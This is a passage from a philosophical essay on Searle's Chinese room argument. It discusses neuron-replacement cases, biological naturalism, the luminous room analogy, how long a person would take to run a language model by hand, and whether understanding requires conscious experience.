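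Mogensen resists the argument partly by appealing to vagueness. Just as there may be no fact about exactly when a man becomes bald, there may be no fact about whether some creatures are conscious. If Joe is such a creature, we can't assume that he has definite, faint experiences that he misdescribes. Chalmers considered gradual change, but he assumed that there would always be something definite it is like to be a halfway case.

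### From experience to understanding

Chalmers's argument is about experience and can't simply be transferred to understanding. Joe's case is strange because he sincerely judges that he sees bright red when he doesn't. But judging requires understanding. If a patient's understanding faded completely, she wouldn't be wrong about how much she understood, because she would no longer have thoughts about it.

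The same difficulty arises if only part of the brain is replaced. Suppose, as a simplification, that one region handles words for food, and surgeons replace only that region with chips. If Searle is right, the patient might lose her understanding of "hamburger" while she still understands "word", "know" and "mean". She would still say that the man in the story didn't eat his hamburger because it was burnt. If asked whether she knows what the word means, she would sincerely but wrongly say yes. That is about as hard to believe as Joe's mistake about the uniforms. This implausibility gives us some reason to think that a person with the chips would still understand, provided that the chips could do the neurons' work.

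Chalmers thinks his argument extends to the Chinese room. Surgeons could replace the neurons with tiny people instead of chips. These people could then take over one another's work, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until a single person did it all on paper. Chalmers says the system would still have experiences if it kept the brain's causal organisation, although the person doing the paperwork wouldn't share them. The paper system would run far too slowly to take over part of a living brain, so he suggests comparing it with a slowed-down brain instead.

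If all of this works, it would refute Searle's claim that no program is sufficient for understanding. But it applies only to programs that reproduce the relevant organisation of a brain. It wouldn't show that Schank's program understood anything, or that any other program did merely because its answers were as good as a person's.

### Storms, hearts and calculators

Searle thinks that people who expect a simulated brain to understand are confusing simulation with duplication. A simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and he sees no reason to expect a simulation of understanding, love or pain to produce the real thing.

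But artificial things can sometimes do what the originals do. An artificial heart made of plastic and metal pumps blood, because anything that moves blood around the body in the right way is pumping it. A computer simulation of a heart, however detailed, does not move blood. Some simulations, however, do duplicate what they simulate. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator still adds and multiplies. If understanding is a kind of computation, then simulating it would be enough to produce it.

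Searle would question the calculator example, since he doesn't think a computer knows what "4" means. He poses a dilemma for the idea that minds process information. If processing information requires knowing what the information is about, computers don't do it. If it requires only inputs and outputs that somebody can interpret as information, computers do it, but so do stomachs and rainstorms. The second half of the dilemma fails for the same reason as his stomach example, but the first half shows why the calculator won't persuade him, since its answer is correct whether or not it understands arithmetic.

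Understanding resembles addition in some ways. A simulated Chinese speaker can give you directions that get you to a real station, whereas simulated rain can't water a real garden. A simulated argument can also be valid. So if understanding is the ability to draw the right conclusions and use them, a good enough simulation would have it. Searle thinks this ability is an effect of understanding that can occur without it, as he believes it does in the room. If he is right, understanding is more like rain. We can't decide which comparison is better just by distinguishing simulation from duplication.

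Replacing neurons with chips blurs the distinction further. Chalmers's first chip takes in and releases real chemicals, so it is an artificial neuron in the same sense as an artificial heart. Once two neighbouring neurons have been replaced, their chips can exchange digital signals instead. By the end, brain chemistry remains, if at all, only where the chips connect to the body, and the whole system looks much more like a computer running a simulation. Yet every chip still does what the neuron it replaced did for the rest of the system. Searle has to say that something essential other than this organisation was lost along the way.

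### What are the brain's causal powers?

Searle's own view, biological naturalism, is that the brain's particular causal powers produce consciousness and intentionality. "Whatever else intentionality is, it is a biological phenomenon", he wrote in 1980, and he thought it was as likely as lactation or photosynthesis to depend on its specific biochemistry. He pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of those processes to produce milk or sugar.

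Searle accuses his opponents of a hidden dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body. He argues that if the same program could run on neurons, silicon or even an immaterial soul, then what makes something a mind has no essential connection with the brain. But being able to be made of many materials doesn't make something immaterial. A bridge can be made of stone, steel or rope, and a functionalist can say that a mind, like a bridge, still has to be made of something.

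The comparison with milk is more useful to Searle, because it shows that his view needn't be mysterious. But we can identify milk without knowing how a cow makes it, test its chemistry, and find out which steps in its production are essential and which a factory could do differently. Nobody has a comparable test of understanding that both Searle and his opponents would accept.

Searle's critics complain that he never says which of the brain's powers matter. He says that anything capable of producing intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and he calls this a "trivial consequence" of his view. It is trivial because "causal powers" here means whatever powers produce intentionality. The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the relevant powers appear to lie in the "patterns of interconnectivity" that carry out the right information processing. If so, a computer could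 have them.

Searle can reasonably say that scientists must find out which causal powers of the brain produce understanding. People knew that willow bark relieved pain long before they knew which chemical was responsible. His critics suggested, in what he called the many mansions reply, that engineers might one day build devices with the right causal processes, whatever those turn out to be. He had no objection, except that anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim that running a program is enough for understanding.

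But Searle also claims to know that some materials lack the powers. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described how to build a computer from toilet paper and small stones, and Searle says that these are "the wrong kind of stuff" to have intentionality. If nobody knows which powers matter, it is hard to see how he can be sure. Similarly, someone who didn't know what willow bark contained couldn't have said which other plants would fail to relieve pain.

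### Recent attempts to name them

Seth has tried to say more about what biology might contribute. He uses "biological naturalism" for the idea that only living systems, though perhaps not all of them, are conscious. This is stricter than Searle's view in one respect, because Searle required only the right causal powers and left open what else might have them.

Seth argues that in a brain it is hard to separate what the system does from what it is. Engineers design computers so that a program gives the same result on any suitable machine, which lets programmers ignore what happens inside the transistors. Brains evolved without any need to separate software from hardware. A neuron's signals affect its chemistry and structure, which in turn affect its signals, and the cell also has to keep itself alive. Seth also draws on the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's idea of "mortal computation", in which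 a computation can't be separated from the particular hardware that runs it. Ordinary computers use energy on error correction to keep every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0. Brains use so little energy that Seth doubts they could work this way.

Godfrey-Smith's *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* tries to explain subjective experience through cognitive processes that are part of an organism's metabolism, the chemical activity that keeps it alive. SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) describes a proposal that the brain does compute, but mixes discrete and continuous processes and has no clean division between software and hardware.

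Seth says his arguments make the computational view less plausible without disproving it. They are a good reason to doubt that a digital computer could copy a brain exactly. But the brains of any two Chinese speakers also differ in countless details, and both speakers understand the hamburger story. To show that an inexact copy would have no mind, Seth needs to identify a difference that matters. Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. Engineers could presumably build some of them into a machine, and Seth thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

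The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel complains in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* that biological naturalists don't always make clear which property of animals computers lack, or why it matters. Critics had made the same complaint about Searle. Schwitzgebel identifies one version of the view on which computers can't achieve some important kind of function or behaviour. This version is closer to functionalism than it looks. If nitric oxide matters only because of how it coordinates cells, anything that coordinated them in the same way would do just as well.

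Block's *Can only meat machines be conscious?* (2025) is about the possibility that the material matters even when the function is the same. Block distinguishes a role from its realizer, the physical mechanism that fills the role. For example, a fragile thing breaks when you hit it. Breaking when hit is the role, and the realizer is whatever in the thing's structure makes it break, which may be different in a wine glass and a biscuit. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?*, Block thinks many theories of consciousness cover only computational roles and leave out the possibility that the biological mechanisms beneath them are also necessary. He admits that someone might describe those mechanisms as computations too, but argues that at some lower level we reach something that isn't computational.

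An argument in Chalmers's 1995 paper applies to this proposal. The molecules in your brain change all the time while your neurons keep doing the same work. If the material doing this work could affect experience, Chalmers argues, your experiences might be changing constantly without your noticing, and only function gives us a principled way to say which changes matter. This goes too far, because Block could draw a clear line by saying that replacing one molecule with another of the same kind makes no difference, but replacing the chemical signals between neurons with electronic ones does. He would still need evidence that experience changes when we cross that line, and the person with the chips in her head would report that nothing had changed.

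Seth and Block write about consciousness, whereas Searle's 1980 argument was about understanding. Seth separates consciousness from intelligence. He defines intelligence by what a system can do, and he counts reasoning and linguistic competence as parts of it. If following the hamburger story takes only reasoning and a command of language, a machine could do it without being alive or feeling anything. Biology would then be necessary for understanding only if understanding requires experience.

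## Can our intuition about the room be trusted?

Searle gives very little argument that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese. Imagining himself as the man, he writes only that it seems to him "quite obvious" that he would not understand a word of the Chinese stories. Most readers agree, and many also agree that nothing else in the room understands them. We have different grounds for these two judgements. The man can tell us whether he understands, but we have only our own reaction to the idea that the man and his papers together understand. Searle could hardly imagine anyone finding that idea plausible who was not "in the grip of an ideology".

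### What the man knows about himself

In 2002 the philosopher Larry Hauser questioned even the judgement that the man doesn't understand Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accused Searle of inferring "I understand nothing" from "it seems to me that I understand nothing". Descartes made a similar mistake when he argued that he could exist without his body because he could clearly imagine doing so. People who understand a language normally know that they do, but Hauser thinks the man might be an exception.

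People can understand more than they think they do. A woman who is sure she has forgotten her school French may laugh at a joke in a French film. But she discovers that she still understands some French because it has an effect on her. Chinese has no such effect on the man. He can't translate a line of the story into English, and he can't pick out the character for "hamburger" when shown a hamburger. If he understands Chinese unconsciously, this makes no difference to anything he does apart from following the rules. We can therefore be confident that he doesn't understand it, though more because of what he can't do than because of how things seem to him.

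The philosopher Tim Crane suggested in 1991 that a man who memorised the rules and then lived among Chinese people would soon work out what the symbols mean. He probably would, but he would learn as any traveller does, by noticing what people say when they hand over food, rather than from the program.

### Stories that push the other way

In his 1980 comment on Searle's paper, Dennett called the room an "intuition pump", a term he coined while discussing it with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. An intuition pump is a story that gets its force from the reaction it produces in the reader, and its details can determine that reaction. Searle's story puts us in the place of the man who carries out the steps, and Margaret Boden pointed out that we unsurprisingly miss the larger picture from there.

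Other details produce the opposite reaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a thought experiment from 1984 in which Cole imagines that each of his neurons is conscious. Each neuron knows about the chemicals around it and the signals it passes on, but none understands English. The neurons would find it implausible that their combined activity produces someone who does. Steven Pinker retells a science-fiction story about aliens who can't believe that humans think, because our heads are full of meat.

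The neurons and the aliens are wrong in much the same way as someone who looks at a man with a pile of papers and feels sure that no understanding could come of it. Their mistake shows that this kind of reaction would mislead us about brains, the one case where we already know the answer, though it doesn't show that the room understands Chinese. Searle could reply that he knows brains produce understanding because he has one, but having a brain gives him no knowledge of what the man and his papers produce together.

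Dennett also suspects that people are sure of Searle's conclusion partly because they "so intensely want it to be true". Perhaps they do, but some AI researchers presumably want it to be false, and neither wish is evidence about whether the room understands Chinese.

### When should an intuition give way?

Block made a more careful objection in 1980, writing that Searle's argument "depends for its force on intuitions that certain entities do not think", and that such intuitions should sometimes give way to other considerations. If we discovered that certain robots belong to the same natural kind as people (a group whose members share a real underlying nature, as mammals do), we might have to adjust our concept of understanding to include them.

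People once thought it obvious that whales were fish, since they live in the sea and have fins. Biologists classify them as mammals because this explains why they breathe air and suckle their young, and most of us have accepted the correction. Block is right that our intuitions about "understanding" could be corrected in the same way, but biologists had a successful theory, and Block needs a comparable theory of understanding.

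Jerome Wakefield discussed this possibility in 2003. As he presents the objection, a computational account of meaning is a scientific theory, so we should judge it by what it explains, not by whether it fits our intuitions about rooms. Wakefield himself thinks computational accounts have a serious problem, because they leave the meaning of a state indeterminate. If he is right, they don't yet give us grounds to reject anyone's intuition. Block's objection shows only that Searle's intuition could be mistaken.

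### Is the dispute only about a word?

Pinker thinks Searle is "merely exploring facts about the English word *understand*". On his view, people hesitate to use the word when a case lacks some of the usual features, and nothing of scientific importance depends on whether they use it.

Searle had tried to block this kind of reply in 1980. When critics told him that understanding comes in different kinds and levels, and that whether someone understands is sometimes a matter for decision, he answered "of course, of course". He said he needed only clear cases, such as himself, who understands English, and his adding machine, which understands nothing. A word with a vague boundary, such as "bald", can still mark a real difference.

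This is a good answer for the man. He could cook a hamburger from an English recipe but not from a Chinese one, and that would be true even if English had no word for understanding. But the whole system is not a clear case. People never had to decide whether the word applies to such a system, because nobody had met one that used a man and a rule book to converse perfectly in Chinese. If Searle counts the system as a clear case of not understanding, he assumes what his opponents deny.

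His opponents can't settle the matter by choosing a definition either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Schank explained in 1978 that by "understands" he meant that SAM can build a causal chain of what happened in a story. SAM did understand stories in this sense, but a critic could agree and still deny that SAM knew what a hamburger was. By 2015 Schank was saying that no computer can "understand when you tell it something". The psychologist Howard Gardner, who sides with Searle about the room, thinks that the people who credit it with understanding are the ones stretching the word.

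Herbert Simon, whom Searle had cited as a believer in strong AI, returned to the question in a 2002 paper with Stuart Eisenstadt. They conceded that a program able to pass the Turing test need not understand, and claimed only that some programs do understand by ordinary standards. They insisted that nobody can test this claim without first defining "understand". Their demand is reasonable, but Searle would accept only a definition under which the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, and his opponents would reject any that ruled out every computer in advance.

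### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, constructed an argument with the same form as Searle's and a conclusion that we know to be false. In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands imagine a critic who replies:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
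3. Forces alone don't constitute luminance and aren't sufficient for it.
4. Therefore electricity and magnetism don't constitute light and aren't sufficient for it.

The critic supports the third premise with a story. A man stands in a dark room and pumps a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, the moving magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room should be luminous. The room stays pitch-black, so the critic concludes that light can't be electromagnetic.

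The critic is wrong because the man moves the magnet much too slowly. At one stroke a second, he produces a wave about 300,000 kilometres long, which no human eye could detect. Visible light oscillates hundreds of trillions of times a second, and the Churchlands say the magnet is too slow by a factor of 10^15. Maxwell could truthfully insist that the room contains luminance too weak to see, but the Churchlands expect his audience would have laughed at him.

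The comparison works well against the judgement about the whole system. The magnet's room would look dark to us whether or not Maxwell was right, so its darkness is no evidence against him. Similarly, a visitor to Searle's room would see only a man copying characters, whether or not the system understood Chinese. The Churchlands add that the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley found it unintelligible that waves in the air could be sound. They agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but deny that he can tell this from how the room seems to him.

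The luminous room comparison is less useful for working out what would settle the question. Physicists could compare electromagnetic waves with light and check whether the two behave alike in every respect. The Churchlands recommend the same kind of research for the mind, but Searle would not accept a perfect match in behaviour as proof of understanding. A supporter of strong AI would have to compare something other than behaviour, and the luminous room doesn't show what that would be.

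### Searle's answer to the Churchlands

Searle (1990) replied in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* that light differs from symbols. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects, which scientists can investigate. Symbols as such have no effects except to bring about the next step when a machine runs the program, so future research has nothing to uncover about 0s and 1s.

Searle then argues that the comparison with magnetism fails if the Churchlands mean the program in the abstract, because an abstract program has no causal powers. He allows that the comparison may hold if they mean the physics of the computer, but says this doesn't help strong AI, which treats the physics of the machine as irrelevant.

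The choice leaves out causal organisation, which machines made of different materials can share. Researchers could discover that the right organisation produces understanding, just as they discovered that light consists of oscillating electric and magnetic fields. Searle's only reason here for thinking they won't is his premise that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics.

He supports the premise by pointing out that the symbols in the room, like the tally marks, allow more than one interpretation. The bored man could treat them as chess moves, and a woman looking in through the window could read them as stock-market predictions. But on a causal theory of meaning, neither reading affects what the symbols mean.

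Searle also denies that he relies on common sense. He says the Churchlands write as if strong AI claimed that computers might turn out to think, when it claims that anything running the right program *must* think. One counterexample would refute that claim, but given the systems reply, the man's ignorance of Chinese is not by itself a counterexample. Searle still needs either the intuition about the whole system or an independent defence of his premise about syntax.

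### How slow is the man?

Pinker thinks Searle has slowed down mental computation until we no longer recognise it as understanding, just as the man with the magnet in the luminous room has slowed down the waves until we no longer see them as light.

A language model gives a rough idea of how slow Searle's man would be. The model contains parameters, which are numbers set during training, and it uses them in a long series of multiplications and additions to produce each token (a word or part of a word). Suppose that each parameter requires two operations per token, and that the man takes ten seconds over each operation. With a small model of 124 million parameters, one token takes him

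124,000,000 × 2 × 10 = 2,480,000,000 seconds,

or about 79 years without a break. Many larger models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and these are called the active ones. If 49 billion parameters are active, a single token takes him about 31,000 years.

The person in the room also has to process the story before he can answer. Searle's burnt-hamburger story and the question about it come to 44 words in English, or perhaps 50 tokens.

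| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 124 million | 49 billion |
| Operations per token | 248 million | 98 billion |
| Time for one token by hand | 79 years | 31,000 years |
| Time for 50 tokens by hand | 3,900 years | 1.6 million years |

A chip that performed a trillion of these operations a second would finish the small model's token in a quarter of a millisecond.

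The man is also far slower than a brain. Dennett cites a 1980s estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At ten seconds per operation, the man would need more than 300 million years to do what the brain does in one second. The estimate is very rough, but it suggests that he is too slow by a factor of about 10^16, so he falls even further short than the magnet does.

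People probably imagine the room as a man who looks up a few characters and returns an answer within a few hours. This man could not run even the small model. Our confidence that the room contains no understanding is therefore a reaction to a much simpler scene than the one Searle needs. The numbers don't refute Searle, because he can suppose that the man lives as long as necessary. He would also say that a billion meaningless steps are no better than ten. But the numbers do give us a reason not to treat our first reaction as reliable.

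### Does slowness matter to understanding?

Dennett believes that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time can't look after itself. Searle concludes that no program could by itself produce mental states with content. Dennett thinks some people accept this because they confuse it with a claim about speed, that no digital computer could be programmed to control the quick, intelligent behaviour of a normal person.

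Dennett thought in 1987 that the second claim might be true. He speculated that if molecules inside each neuron process information, a chip simulating them might never keep up. The right program would then be no more useful than perfect missile defence software that ran a thousand times too slowly to intercept anything. Chatbots that reply within seconds have since made such a limit less likely for conversation, though guiding a body through a busy kitchen is a harder test. Even if the limit exists, it doesn't support Searle, because his claim covers even the fastest computer.

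Tim Maudlin disagrees with Dennett about the importance of speed. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports his conclusion that even extreme slowness doesn't violate any necessary condition for thinking or consciousness. It adds that meeting aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we fail to understand our own languages.

Maudlin has the stronger argument about understanding, and some of Dennett's own examples support him. Dennett allows that in a universe where everything important happened a hundred times more slowly, an intelligent creature could slow down by the same factor without losing anything. He also mentions the suggestion that some patients with Parkinson's disease have brains that are terribly slow but otherwise normal. Such a patient might fail to get out of the way of a car and still understand what a car is. The hamburger story doesn't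 change while the man works on it, so his slowness is no reason to deny that the system understands it.

If Maudlin is right, nobody can dismiss the room just because it is too slow. A supporter of strong AI who believes a fast computer would understand Chinese should say the same of the man and his papers after 1.6 million years, provided they run the same program. She can still use the slowness to explain why this is hard to believe.

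### What philosophers say

In a 1995 exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books, Dennett called the Chinese room "amazingly popular" among "non-experts" and claimed that almost everyone who knew the field had dismissed it long ago. Later evidence about philosophers looks different. Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, including one about the Chinese room. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), 67 per cent said the room doesn't understand Chinese and 18 per cent said it does. Fewer than 1,785 may have answered this question, which PhilPapers placed among the more specialised ones.

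The result doesn't mean that two thirds of philosophers accept Searle's argument. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* gives the wording as "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?" The Churchlands would have had to choose "doesn't understand", although they think the argument fails. The question also seems to be about the whole room, but someone thinking only of the man would have given the same answer.

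SelfAwarePatterns reports that 33 per cent of respondents in the same survey were functionalists about consciousness, nearly twice the share who said the room understands. Unless very different people answered the two questions, many functionalists must think this particular room doesn't understand. Their views are consistent if they believe the room has the wrong kind of organisation, as Andy Clark believes about Schank's program.

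The survey shows that the intuition is common among people who have studied philosophy, but not what produces it. Most of them probably read about the room in Searle's version, where one man handles symbols that look to him like meaningless squiggles. To find out which details produce the intuition, an experimenter would have to give different versions to people who had never heard of the room. In one version the man might answer within a minute, in another he might take 3,900 years, and in a third the same program might run on a chip, with no man involved.

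## Why would understanding require conscious experience?

Searle's 1980 argument was about understanding and intentionality, so it doesn't support the claim about consciousness in his 2010 summary. Even if no program can make anything understand Chinese, a program might make something conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the possibility of a robot with the consciousness of a dog and no grasp of language.

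Searle's later view depends on the claim that nothing can understand unless it is conscious or at least could be. David Chalmers noted in 1996 that consciousness had become the real issue in Searle's later writings, because Searle takes it to be necessary for intentionality. If Searle is right, any evidence that computers aren't conscious is also evidence that they don't understand. But the Chinese room thought experiment doesn't establish this requirement, so it needs a separate argument.

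### Wanting water and wanting H2O

Around 1990, Searle argued for what he calls the connection principle, under which any unconscious intentional state that we attribute to a system must be "in principle accessible to consciousness" (quoted in González Castán 1999, *The Connection Principle and the classificatory scheme of reality*).

The argument starts from the fact that we always think of a thing in one way rather than another. Water is H2O, but a thirsty child who has never heard of chemistry wants it as water and not as H2O. Searle calls this the "aspectual shape" of her desire. He then argues roughly as follows:

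1. Every state with original intentionality presents its object under some aspect.
2. Facts about neurons and behaviour, described from the outside, don't determine that aspect.
3. While a mental state is unconscious, it consists only of processes in neurons.
4. Therefore an unconscious state can have an aspect only because it could become conscious.

Under the principle, you can believe that Paris is in France while you are asleep, since you could wake up and think about it, but a computer that can never be conscious can't believe this.

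A functionalist will reject the second premise. The child goes to the tap and ignores a bottle labelled "H2O", and the states that cause her to do so seem to be what makes her desire a desire for water rather than for H2O. Searle would say that these states are only evidence of how she thinks of water. According to *Consciousness and the first person* (2007), he is assuming that only a conscious state can, in itself, represent a thing in one way rather than another. This is intuitive, but a frog's visual system might represent a fly as a small moving speck rather than as an insect, whether or not the frog experiences anything.

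Kurthen and Linke (2010), in *The ontology of aspectual shape*, accuse Searle of treating three questions as one: whether a state exists, what makes it the state it is, and how it appears to the person who has it. An unconscious desire doesn't appear to anyone in any way, but something could still make it a desire for water.

The final step also has a problem. Schröder (2010), in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, points out that a state that could become conscious is not yet conscious, so its potential consciousness can't preserve its aspect as actual consciousness would. If a woman absorbed in a conversation gets up and fills a glass at the tap without thinking about it, we would normally say she did so because she wanted water. But if her desire has no aspect while it is unconscious, the fact that it was a desire *for water* can't explain what she did. Prata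 (2022), in *A Teoria Disposicional de Searle e o Problema da Causação Mental Inconsciente*, argues for this kind of reason that Searle's view is incompatible with unconscious mental causation.

Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, argue that Searle has no version of the principle that is both plausible and in conflict with mainstream psychology. Linguists such as Noam Chomsky believe that English speakers follow grammatical rules they have never consciously considered. If Searle means only that some thought with the same content could be conscious, these rules satisfy the principle, because linguists consciously think about them. If he means that the same unconscious state could have been conscious, he is probably wrong about some states. When people have a word on the tip of their tongue, they can guess its first letter and number of syllables better than chance, so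 the word is already affecting them. But if that state had been conscious, they would have remembered the word, and remembering it is arguably a different state.

Fodor and Lepore call this a technical objection. Searle can survive it because, to deny understanding to a computer, he needs to claim only that something that is never conscious, and never could be, has no intentional states. Fodor and Lepore find this plausible, and they say psychologists needn't deny it because the creatures psychologists study are all conscious at least some of the time. But they think Searle gives no reason to believe it except that he can't think of anything else that could separate original intentionality from an imitation. They say he hasn't ruled out other differences, even relative humidity.

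### Two people listening to the news

Supporters of the phenomenal intentionality theory try to supply the missing reason. They hold that our mental states are about things, at least in the basic cases, because of what it is like to be in them. Pautz calls this a "consciousness first" approach, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality*. In *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, Kriegel describes the guiding idea that this aboutness, or intentionality, enters the world with a certain kind of experience and can then be passed on to things that have no experience. A hamburger recipe, for example, would be about hamburgers because of somebody's conscious thoughts. Terence Horgan wrote in 2013 that the real moral of the Chinese room is that original intentionality requires states with this kind of experience.

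Horgan and Tienson (2002) defend the theory by imagining your "phenomenal duplicate", a creature whose experiences have always been exactly like yours. It could otherwise be very different from you, even a brain in a vat.

1. When you see a picture hanging crooked, your duplicate has an experience exactly like yours.
2. Either experience is accurate only if there is a picture there and it is crooked.
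3. You and your duplicate need have nothing relevant in common except your experiences.
4. So experience alone can make a state about a crooked picture.

If this is right, causal connections to the world can't be the source of all meaning, since no picture has ever affected the brain in the vat. But a supporter of causal theories will deny that the second premise is true of the brain. Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that a brain in a vat couldn't wonder whether it was one, because nothing connects its words to brains or vats. Horgan and Tienson's premise is easier to accept for "crooked" than for "picture". Something can look tilted to a creature that has never encountered a tilted object, but it is less clear that experience alone could give it the idea of a picture, which is something people make.

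The argument also has to cover thought, because the man in the room can see the characters without understanding them. Horgan and Tienson claim that there is something it is like to think that rabbits have tails, and that it differs from what it is like to think that collections of undetached rabbit parts have "tail-subsets". They are answering the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who argued that a speaker's behaviour could never determine which of two such things she meant. Horgan and Tienson believe that her experience determines it.

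In 1994 Galen Strawson gave a simpler example, in which two people hear the same news broadcast in French but only one understands French. Listening is a very different experience for the one who understands. Strawson calls the extra element "understanding-experience". The man in the room could make the same comparison by himself, since he has this experience when he reads the English story but not when he reads the Chinese one.

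Sceptics about this kind of experience suggest that the French speaker merely has extra images, feelings and inner speech. Horgan and Tienson answer with ambiguous sentences such as "Visiting relatives can be boring", which you can hear as a remark about guests or about going to see your family. The experience differs between the two readings, even though the words are the same. Horgan and Tienson also describe reaching for a tool in a cabinet while deep in conversation. You think that the tool is there, but you don't put the thought into words, even silently.

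These examples make it hard to deny that understanding often changes our experience, but they don't show that every thought has its own experience. *Character (Alone) Doesn't Count* (2015) describes Oscar, who could have either of two beliefs about the flag of Nepal while picturing the flag as well as he can remember it. His image and the focus of his attention would be the same in both cases, and the only difference in his experience seems to be the words he says to himself. One could reply that such similar beliefs should feel similar. But if the inner words are the only difference, we still need to explain what gives them their meaning.

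Bailey and Richards (2013) object in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality* that experience could determine content only if the two varied together in a certain way, and that nobody has shown they do. Even if they do, experience might not be the source of the content. The French speaker can also repeat the news to a friend, answer questions about it and act on a storm warning. His experience might result from whatever gives him these abilities.

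### What Jane learned about smoking

Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, gives a different reason to connect understanding with experience. In one example, Jane has smoked for fifteen years and knows the dangers. Then a colleague who smokes gets lung cancer, and Jane quits. She has no new evidence about her own risk, but according to Bourget she now *grasps* what she had only believed. Similarly, you may know that the Sun has about 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth, but you grasp this better when you picture a basketball next to an apple seed.

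Bourget compares two explanations. On the inferential theory, you grasp a claim to the extent that you can draw conclusions from it and act on it. On the phenomenal theory, to grasp a claim in thought is to have an experience with that claim as its content. He makes several objections to the inferential theory:

- It is hard to state precisely. Every claim has infinitely many consequences, and a brain can draw only finitely many of them. If your grasp of a claim were the proportion you could draw, nobody would grasp anything.
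- Inference doesn't seem to be enough. Bourget knows that the Sun's volume is 1.412 × 10^18 cubic kilometres, and he can infer that the Sun is bigger than his house and would make a bad tennis ball. But he doesn't think he grasps how big it is. If the exponent were 19, nothing in his mind would seem different.
- Inference doesn't seem to be necessary either. Someone looking at a rectangle grasps its shape even if she can't work out that two triangles would make it up.
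- The theory makes a good explanation circular. We want to say that Jane acted on her belief because she came to grasp it. If grasping it *is* being disposed to act on it, this explains nothing.

A supporter of the inferential theory could answer the first objection by counting only the consequences that matter for some purpose, but she would have to say which ones matter. The objection about Jane is harder to answer. But the phenomenal theory has trouble with the basketball example. A basketball is about 24 centimetres across, and a ball with 1/1,300,000 of its volume would be about 2 millimetres across, smaller than an apple seed. So the picture is wrong, although it feels just as illuminating as a correct one. Bourget accepts that people in such cases may grasp a vaguer relation than the one they believe in. He also distinguishes grasping from the feeling of having understood, which can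 be mistaken.

In *Why Mary Left Her Room*, McSweeney accepts Bourget's case against the inferential theory but gives a different account of the experience. On her view, we grasp something when we match an object presented in experience with one we were already thinking about.

Whichever account is right, Jane and the man in the room lack different things. Before her colleague fell ill, Jane knew what "smoking is dangerous" meant, believed it and could explain it. The man in the room can't do any of this with the Chinese story. Bourget also allows that a person who sees no colours can really want a red shirt, so on his view a thought can be about something the thinker doesn't grasp. A computer without experience might then be in Jane's original position with everything it says. Its understanding would be seriously limited, but it wouldn't be the "zero" that Searle attributes to computers.

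### Meaning without awareness of meaning

In 1987 Daniel Dennett accused Searle of confusing the claim that you can't get semantics from syntax with the claim that you can't get *consciousness* of semantics from syntax. The man in the room isn't aware of any meaning in the Chinese characters, which supports the second claim. It supports the first only if nothing can have meaning for a system that isn't aware of that meaning.

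If the phenomenal intentionality theory is true, Searle hasn't confused anything, because there is no original meaning without consciousness. Dennett's objection is therefore only as good as the case for unconscious meaning. Block gives that case some support. In an essay in *The Future of the Brain*, he writes that thought, reasoning, memory and decision can all occur unconsciously. He thinks consciousness and cognition can affect each other but are different in kind.

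Skilled reading also suggests that some understanding happens without conscious experience. When you read that a customer left the waitress a large tip, you don't consider whether "tip" might mean a piece of advice or the end of a stick. Your mind uses information about restaurants to select the right meaning before you are aware of what the sentence means. This process is a kind of understanding, and you experience only its result.

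Searle can say that the process is just activity in neurons, and that we describe it as choosing a meaning because it leads to a conscious thought that has a meaning. He can also point out that every clear example of unconscious understanding comes from a creature that is conscious at other times. Both replies are fair. The examples show that understanding doesn't need an experience at each step, but they don't show that it could exist in something that never has any experience.

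Bourget also defends the role of experience by saying that we have many conscious thoughts we don't notice. Noticing an experience takes memory, attention and some way to report it, and our brains are usually busy with other things. This is possible, but it would make the phenomenal theory difficult to use to argue that a computer doesn't understand. If people can have experiences of understanding that they can't detect in themselves, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that a machine has none.

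### "Now I can go on"

Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) questioned whether any inner experience could be what understanding is. In sections 143 to 155 of *Philosophical Investigations*, he discusses a pupil learning to continue a series of numbers. In one example, A writes down

1, 5, 11, 19, 29

and B, who has been watching, says "Now I can go on."

B might have tried several formulas and found that n² + n − 1 fits, or noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10. He might only have felt that it was easy, or felt nothing in particular and just written down 41. Since B understands in all these cases, none of these experiences is necessary for understanding the series. None is sufficient either, because the formula could come into B's head without his knowing how to use it, and he could feel that it was easy just before writing down 40 instead of 41.

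Wittgenstein concludes that we shouldn't think of understanding as a mental process going on behind these others. B is justified in saying that he can go on because of the circumstances, such as his having learned algebra and used formulas successfully before. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that we learn language from people who correct what we say and do, since they can't inspect our experiences.

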